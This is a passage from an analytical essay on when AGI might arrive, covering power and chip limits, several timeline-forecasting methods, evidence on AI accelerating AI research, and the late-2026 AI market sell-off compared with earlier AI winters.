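Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit that developers would reach. Its estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much computation. By 2030, however, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

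27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI then estimated that the capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to ordinary computing and 30 to AI. The company with the largest share might use 26% of the AI capacity for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run would need.

AI's power supply has grown faster than this central estimate. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a total of 29.6 gigawatts at AI data centres, nearly what Epoch AI had expected for the United States alone in 2030. The Decoder gives a much lower figure, just over 10 gigawatts, for the chips sold by January 2026. Some of the gap may come from cooling and other equipment, which in Epoch AI's example raised the power needed per chip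 from 700 to 1,700 watts. Even if the United States had only 10 gigawatts of AI capacity at the start of 2026, that was more than triple the figure of about 3 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI had assumed growth of 47% a year, which would have roughly doubled capacity in that time.

Growth could still slow. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that electricity use by all data centres would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, when the average draw would be 108 gigawatts. It also warned that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

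Obstacles like these seem more likely to delay the largest training runs than to prevent them. Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a run would cost about 40% as much as its chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to build power plants too. But new gas or solar plants take three to five years, so a company would need to commit to building them by about 2027 to power a run in 2030.

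### More from the same hardware

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but found that scaling is now running into shortages of data and computing, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel said effort is moving towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin's article on the report adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

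The panel is right that these inputs are becoming scarce and expensive, but the supply of chips was still more than doubling each year when the panel published. Having models reason for longer doesn't avoid the shortage, because it uses the same chips and electricity. The panel wrote that five more years at the current pace should surprise people as much as the last five, and it did not predict that AI would stall.

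Better algorithms are a more promising way around the limits. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to reach the same performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed set of chips can do the work of about 2.8 times as many after a year (2^(12/8)). Other estimates of the yearly gain go as high as 60 times.

Much of that range arises because the estimates measure different things. The low estimate is based on how well models predict text. The highest ones compare the first model to reach some benchmark score with the cheapest later model that matches it. The later model may have learned from the first one's answers, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. If efficiency at the frontier also grew 60-fold a year, the same hardware could do nearly 800 million times as much after five years, which is hard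 to believe. A figure near the low end is probably the better guide to when AGI will arrive, though Ho and colleagues' data mostly predate reasoning models.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on a growing supply of chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the benefits of some improvements appear only in large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too.

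### If the inputs slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd, who sees a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and Dwarkesh Patel, who has argued that it is not just around the corner, similarly conclude that AGI is most likely to arrive before these limits slow growth, and that each later year has a lower chance. Computing power, funding and the number of researchers are growing unusually fast this decade. If AGI requires some unknown amount of these resources, developers are more likely to reach that amount in a year when they add a lot.

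Take a forecaster who thinks AGI will need between one and ten billion (10¹⁰) times today's effective computation, meaning physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. She gives each of the ten factors of ten in that range a 10% chance of being the one where AGI arrives. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold, or 1.18 factors of ten:

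log₁₀(5 × 3) × 10% ≈ 12% a year

This adds up to 47% from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. If spending then levels off, so that computation grows only 1.5-fold a year through faster chips, her chance for each later year falls to 6.5%, or to 3.5% if efficiency growth also drops to 1.5-fold.

| After 2030 | Chance each year | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 12% | 2031 | 2034 |
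| Computation slows | 6.5% | 2031 | 2037 |
| Computation and efficiency slow | 3.5% | 2031 | 2043 |

The slowdown mostly delays the later dates and hardly changes her median, because she already put nearly half the probability before it. A more sceptical forecaster who spread her probability over twenty orders of magnitude would give AGI only a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the same slowdown would move her median from 2035 to as late as 2045. Two people can therefore accept the same figures for chips and power and still disagree greatly about whether AGI is near.

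The argument is weaker if AGI depends on a new idea, as many sceptics believe. More chips let researchers test more ideas, but nobody knows how many they will have to test. Even if growth slows after 2030, researchers could still have far more hardware than they have today, and time to find the missing idea.

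## Dates computed from trends and models

To predict AGI's arrival from trends in computing, a forecaster has to guess how much computation AGI needs. Several researchers have tried to replace that guess with a calculation. They start from very different evidence, such as the years of failure since 1956 or the number of operations in a human brain, but each method still depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

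### Counting the years of failure

The simplest calculation uses only the fact that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded. It applies Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

After 70 failures, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72. If 2027 also passes without AGI, the chance for 2028 is 1 in 73, and so on. To find the chance that all 74 years from 2027 to 2100 fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels:

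71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145 ≈ 49%

That leaves a 51% chance of AGI by 2100.

The trouble is where the rule starts. With no failures yet, it gives 1 in 2, so somebody using it in 1956 would have expected even odds of AGI within a year and a 98.6% chance by 2026. Even Simon was less confident than that. If the chance in the first year is 1/300 instead, the chance after n failures is 1 ÷ (n + 300), and the result for 2100 falls to

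1 − 369/443 ≈ 17%

With this first-year chance, the probability of AGI by 2026 would have been only 19%, so 70 years of failure are not surprising. They would not be very surprising with a first-year chance of 1/100 or 1/1,000 either, yet those values give a 30% and a 6% chance of AGI by 2100. The first-year chance is the weakest assumption in this method, and the record of failure does little to narrow it down.

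Davidson (2021) developed this approach for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He chose the starting chance by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists have set out to build. He also varied what counts as a trial, using research effort and computation as well as calendar years.

When the field is growing, the forecast depends on what counts as a trial. If each calendar year is a trial and the first has a 1/300 chance of success, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 2.6%. A trial could instead be a fixed amount of research. If researchers have completed 70 of these trials and, because the field has grown, will complete another 70 in the next ten years, the chance by 2036 is 1 − 369/439, or 16%.

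Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. His summary of the work, *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35%.

These figures are lower than nearly all current forecasts, but they are meant as a starting point and leave out nearly all the evidence now available. A forecaster might start with an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and think the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The odds would then rise from 8:92 to 80:92, which is a 47% chance. So the method mostly affects how much evidence a forecaster should demand before accepting an early date.

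### The brain and evolution as yardsticks

Cotra, in *Biological Anchors* (2020), estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. She took several reference points, or anchors, from biology. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so learning to be an adult took

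10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The anchor at the other extreme was the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her other anchors fell in between and were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as capable as a brain. She weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, better algorithms and spending, which gave a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest.

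The anchors are so far apart that the date depends largely on their weights. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would pass 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, 10³⁵ in 2037 and 10⁴¹ around the end of 2045. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, getting from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ would take 28 years instead of seven. Better algorithms would make all these dates earlier.

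Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor and was not AGI, which shows that the figure for a human lifetime is a poor guide to what present methods need. This doesn't refute Cotra, who put most of the weight on larger anchors because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such estimates, argued more broadly in 2021 that brains and training runs use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses reveals almost nothing about the amount a training run needs. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used estimates of the brain's processing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. I think the evolution anchor is still useful as a rough upper limit, because evolution did produce general intelligence with that much computation. But an upper limit allows almost any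 date before it, and the weakest part of the method is the assumption that biology also indicates the middle of the range.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon allows a much shorter calculation. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

If the time horizon doubles every four months, models would reach a month-long horizon after about 14 months, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach it after about 24 months, in March 2028.

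The dates are close together because the target is only a few doublings away. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Those rates also give dates between June 2027 and February 2028. The post also gives a reason for caution, because Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had less than half of that.

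May 2027 and March 2028 are projected dates for a month-long horizon, not for AGI. A model with that horizon would still fail half the time on month-long tasks, and the tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score. If the required success rate is 80%, the starting horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month, and the dates move to February 2028 and July 2029.

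The delay could be much longer for other kinds of work. If horizons in some part of a lawyer's job are a thousand times shorter than in software, they are ten doublings behind. Even at the same rate of growth, models would not reach a month-long 50% horizon in that work until September 2030 or January 2034.

The weakest assumption is that some particular length of task marks the milestone. Nobody has shown that a system that can do a task that takes a person a month could also do a job, where people build on years of experience with the same colleagues and code. The AI Futures Project used task horizons in its forecasts, but it admits that even for the automated coder, it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

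### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project first forecasts the automated coder, the system an AI company would choose over its whole human programming staff. Its model then follows what such a system does to AI research. When programmers work faster, researchers can set up more experiments, find better algorithms sooner and train a more capable model, which speeds up programming again. The model limits this loop, because experiments also need chips, and because developers have to train a new model before they benefit from most discoveries. (The project added the need for new training runs in August 2026, which made very fast growth after the automated coder less likely.)

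The early version estimated the automated coder's date from METR's horizons. In August 2026 the project added two other starting points, coding uplift and company revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers were then twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

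log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, but the date depends on the present uplift, which is hard to estimate. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold uplift in the spring of 2026, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04-fold would delay the date to the spring of 2030.

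The project noted that the leading company's annual revenue had risen tenfold with every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its forecasters extended that relationship to guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I give this agreement less weight. The same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have biased those choices without their noticing. All three methods also extend the same recent growth in capabilities, so a slowdown would make them all wrong.

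The model's weakest assumption is that its authors can tell, years in advance, what level of each measure an automated coder will need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models like this one as thoroughly as scientists test climate models.

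### How its authors' dates moved

Several newspapers have reported the group's revisions misleadingly, mostly by treating the dates in the scenario *AI 2027* as its authors' median forecasts. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By the time the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved later.

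The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the December 2025 update moved the forecast for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the 2030s. But the article also quotes Kokotajlo saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so the delay should not have been measured from 2027. The 2030s matched Lifland's forecast but not that of Kokotajlo, whose median for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several such articles contained substantial errors.

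The authors also changed milestones. A superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than an automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
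| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group's milestone closest to AGI is a system at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland's dates for it also moved in both directions. His median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's medians for the milestone moved about a year and a half earlier. Besides Opus 4.6, the group cited METR's new task suite and the continued fast growth in horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from five and a half months to four.

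Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. If governments or the industry slowed development, the real dates would be later, but that would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that a system able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their most important piece of evidence was a report on how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

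### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until then, there was little public evidence for a strong feedback loop. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But the company used its own models for those ratings, and a model can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much, for example if it takes over tasks that were already quick.

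The index is also hard to extrapolate. Claude's share rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it gains another 25 percentage points over the next six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If the odds instead grow by the same factor as they did between those measurements, from about 1 to 99 to 26 to 74, the share reaches 92%. Two measurements are too few to tell which path the share is following. The difference matters because Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with late dates should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

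Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion after about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain.

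METR's measured figure was 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They put it five months ahead of the same point in *AI 2027*, even though the scenario as a whole had been running ahead of events. With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, the same sum gives anything from 1.2 to 2.6.

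The claim that AI would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is stronger than it sounds, because AI does little to speed up chip delivery. Suppose that 60% of normal progress comes from more computing power and 40% from better algorithms. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.75 times as fast as normal (0.6 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.7). Since algorithm research also depends on scarce chips for experiments, researchers' own work would probably have to speed up even more.

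Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small, loosely worded survey of its employees in an earlier risk report, and for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

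The years METR used as a baseline for its finding may have been unusually slow, and METR wrote that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback, saying that publishing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

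The redactions could hide reasons to believe the estimate as well as to doubt it. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Lifland and colleagues estimated several dates from the new figure. In the runs of their model where AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Runs that also matched a factor of 1.2 in May gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

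The February date deserves the least trust. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance, so the date comes from rare runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. If METR's evidence was ten times as likely under a true AI effect of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, someone who fully trusted the August model would raise that 4% to only about 29%. The authors could reasonably trust METR more than their own model, and they were already looking for what the model had got wrong. But in that case, a date computed with the same model doesn't strongly support their conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid some of the model's assumptions, though they still depend on recent trends continuing.

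Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His workplace data from OpenAI and Google don't directly contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic has not released comparable data. Anthropic's researchers also use AI mostly as an assistant, and an assistant that fails at long tasks can still save a lot of time on short ones. Naam's evidence is more relevant to the next step, from assistants to a system that needs no human researchers.

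In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's general picture but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

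Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had not released, which may be why Epoch AI's public index had kept rising at about 14 points a year. If the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9, the index would rise by about 27 points a year. Anthropic's next releases should show whether the speedup also appears in tests that the company doesn't run, although a single jump could come from one unusually good model.

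## The market fall of late 2026 and the earlier winters

Forecasts that extend recent trends assume that companies will keep paying for more chips, and in the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt that they would. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, closed at a record $239.24 a share on 6 October. On 4 December it closed at $138.81, 42% lower, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*.

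Shares in some companies that equip or run data centres fell further. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, had lost 60% by about 20 November, and the memory maker Micron had lost 53%, according to Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site summarising a Wall Street Journal analysis. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose more than fourfold after going public, then fell by about three-quarters to roughly its original price.

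Much of this fall reversed very recent gains. Semiconductor shares as a group had doubled before they lost 43%, so they were still 14% above their starting price. The wider American market fell much less: the S&P 500, an index of large companies, was on 20 November 11.6% below its record. By midday on 4 December it had recovered to about 6% below, judging by the level in finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026).

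Part of Nvidia's fall had little to do with AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31.5% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Rally Hits A Wall*. That recovered about a third of their losses. The shares fell again in early December amid reports that Nvidia's quarterly accounts would be late.

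But the scandal does not explain the whole decline. NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found investors had been marking down AI-infrastructure companies since June.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off. It was the first of the leading model developers to list, and it raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. It raised another $26 billion privately, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the first day's close of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion including shares promised to staff, or $1.27 trillion without them. The shares fell 8.5% the next day but stayed above the offer price.

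The sell-off still cost Anthropic money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion. At the higher valuation, the same shares would have raised roughly $108 billion, $27 billion more than the IPO did.

Even so, Anthropic can now pay for a lot of research. Without counting any revenue, the $107 billion from investors would cover more than two and a half years of computing at the third quarter's rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. If the bill keeps growing fourfold annually, the money would last about one year.

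### Spending and revenue

The fall in share prices has not yet reduced planned spending. Earlier in the year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, most of it for AI. By the end of October, their forecasts totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Microsoft had lowered its forecast from about $190 billion to perhaps $170 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), but Alphabet had raised its own. Adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

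These companies can no longer pay for all of this from their current income. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. But Google's cloud revenue rose 103% over the year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

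Few of the figures in this dispute have passed an audit.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Its stock-market filing; interim figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Interim figure, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source; unaudited |
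| Capital spending by four companies, third quarter of 2026 | $207 billion | Quarterly results, normally unaudited |
| Their capital spending for all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |

Anthropic's nine-month revenue was 13 times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier, according to figures in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) at nearly $70 billion. In October, one of Reuters' sources put it at $50 billion and said that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion only at the end of the year.

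At these rates the two developers together earn between $118 billion and $138 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four large companies are spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but it shows how much of the spending depends on growth that has not happened yet.

Profit is harder to judge than revenue. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* cites a net loss of $80.7 billion from Anthropic's filing. Computing bills of about $10 billion a quarter can't explain a loss that large, so it probably includes large accounting charges, such as shares given to staff. A more worrying figure in the article is the $498 billion of infrastructure contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, which is more than seven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

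### How suppliers paid for their customers

Much of the boom's money circulates among the same companies. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, describes the usual pattern. Chipmakers invest in AI developers, which buy their chips. Cloud companies invest in the same developers, which promise to rent their data centres, and lenders then finance new data centres based on those promises. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a campus in Ohio built for OpenAI.

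In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, which spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit before other costs, although it has $3 billion less cash and holds shares of uncertain value. If investors expect the same profit every year and pay 20 times annual profit for the company, the arrangement adds $140 billion to its market value, all of which disappears if the developer stops buying.

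Such a deal isn't necessarily bad. If the developer's own customers eventually pay enough to cover the chips, the chipmaker has only provided money early. But outsiders can't easily tell whether they will, because the chip sales look the same either way.

The rest of the money increasingly comes from debt. Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. Lenders have become choosier. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, and Minevich, citing Reuters, gives a nearly 63% chance that the company defaults within five years.

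Those two CoreWeave figures are probably not separate pieces of evidence. A 63% chance over five years is about 18% a year. If lenders would lose 60 cents of every dollar in a default, their expected loss is

18% × 0.6 ≈ 11% a year

This is almost exactly the extra interest that CoreWeave's bonds paid over American government bonds, which yielded about 5%. So the default estimate seems to be derived from the bond price, and it may overstate the risk of default, since lenders also demand compensation for taking risks.

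Falling share prices can reduce research through the same connections. A developer must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and the shares it offers researchers are worth less. A supplier whose own shares have fallen has less to invest in its customers. A data-centre company that borrows $10 billion at 16% pays $1.6 billion a year in interest, compared with $0.7 billion at 7%, and must either charge more or build less. Developers short of chips would probably cut experiments before turning away paying customers.

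### Whether the economics ever worked

Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that they never did. He has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. His main reason is that the leading developers use similar methods and data, so none can keep a technical advantage for long. Competition then pushes prices down while training becomes more expensive. He adds that unreliable models give customers a poor return, and that many of the companies buying chips depended on Nvidia for financing.

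The argument about competition depends on how much a developer keeps from each sale. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. If the company kept 60% of its $17 billion quarterly revenue after the cost of running its models, it would recover the development cost in one quarter. If rivals' price cuts reduced that to 10%, it would need six quarters, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced them. Both percentages are invented, but they show that fast-growing revenue alone can't settle the dispute.

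Marcus's record on finance is mixed. OpenAI lost its lead and cut some prices, roughly as he expected in 2023, but he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he thought they would. On 16 November, in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares during a crash. Three days later, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. He also wrote before Huang returned to Nvidia, when the interim chief executive seemed likely to finance fewer customers.

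Others think the technology is strong but the building boom is overpriced. Minevich expects AI to keep advancing but many data-centre projects to run into financial trouble between 2028 and 2031. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of the benefits. He thinks a burst bubble would almost surely cause a recession.

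Krugman and Marcus therefore agree about much of the finance, but they disagree about the technology, which matters more for AGI. If models are too unreliable to earn their cost, a bust would reveal a weakness in the method. If investors only paid too much for useful data centres, later owners could buy them cheaply and continue the research. Anthropic's thirteenfold growth is good evidence that customers find its models useful, but weak evidence about profit, particularly while suppliers and investors help to pay for the service.

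### Comparing 2026 with 1974 and 1987

The two earlier downturns differed in who paid and what they got for it.

| | 1974 | 1987 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | ARPA, and in Britain the Science Research Council | Companies, with large government programmes | Large technology companies, lenders, shareholders and customers |
| What people promised | Machines that could do any human work by 1985 | Programs that matched human experts, and machines that could see and talk | AGI within a few years |
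| Was the main method still improving? | Very little on large problems | Very little, because upkeep grew with every rule | Yes on tests, less clearly on long everyday tasks |
| Revenue | Almost none | About half a billion dollars for Lisp machines | $17 billion in a quarter at Anthropic alone |
| What survived | Heuristics, programming languages and speech research | Business-rule software, speech recognition and neural networks | Not yet known |

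The difference in revenue is the best reason to doubt that 2026 will repeat the 1970s, when one agency's decision could remove much of the field's income. 1987 is a closer comparison, because private buyers paid for much of that boom too and specialised hardware companies failed first. But in 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers had made Lisp machines unnecessary, whereas demand for AI computing in 2026 still exceeds supply.

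AI development also depends on a few funders again, this time large technology companies. If two or three of the largest cut their budgets together, revenue from customers could not quickly replace the lost spending.

Railways and the internet offer a different precedent, in which use kept growing after investment crashed. British railway shares collapsed after the mania of 1845, but passengers kept taking more journeys as new lines opened. Telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many of them failed, but the internet kept growing over the cables they left behind.

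AI hardware ages faster than railways or fibre. If chips continue to become about 1.5 times as fast each year, a new chip in 2031 will be about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times as fast as one from 2026. The buildings and power connections should keep more of their value. Railways were also useful without getting faster every year, whereas forecasts of early AGI depend on training runs that keep growing. After a crash, people could use AI more every year even as progress towards AGI slowed.

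### Money that moves between fashions

*我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Dongcha Beating that Huxiu reposted, offers some reassurance from a longer record. Dongcha Beating built a database of 914 AI companies and 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and divided seventy years of AI into 15 fashions, such as expert systems, computer vision and self-driving cars.

Funding for individual AI fashions has often collapsed. Dongcha Beating made 84 year-on-year comparisons of funding for these fashions, and it fell by more than half in 14 of them. Funding for enterprise AI and office automation fell by 86% after 2021. Yet total private investment in AI, as counted by Stanford's AI Index, has not halved in any year since 2013. It fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then reached $344.7 billion in 2025. The outlet concludes that money usually moves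 from one part of AI to another, and that it left the whole field only in the late 1980s. Haigh also counts that period as the one real winter.

This is one outlet's analysis, and its choice of companies and categories affects the result. The unbroken record since 2013 covers only 13 years. The outlet's count of promises has a similar weakness, because Elon Musk alone made 78 of the 239 dated predictions about AI. Developers met 13 of the 239 on time, about a tenth of those now due.

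The database also gives reason to doubt that the old pattern will continue. AI received 35.3% of American venture capital in 2021 and 82.7% in 2026. Developers of frontier models raised $294.2 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, while self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised about $43 billion. Investors leaving frontier models would find few areas of similar size within AI. If they moved their money to self-driving cars, total AI funding might hold up while work on AGI lost most of its support. Much of the present boom's money also comes from large companies' capital budgets, which a count of funding rounds leaves out.

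### What would show a winter
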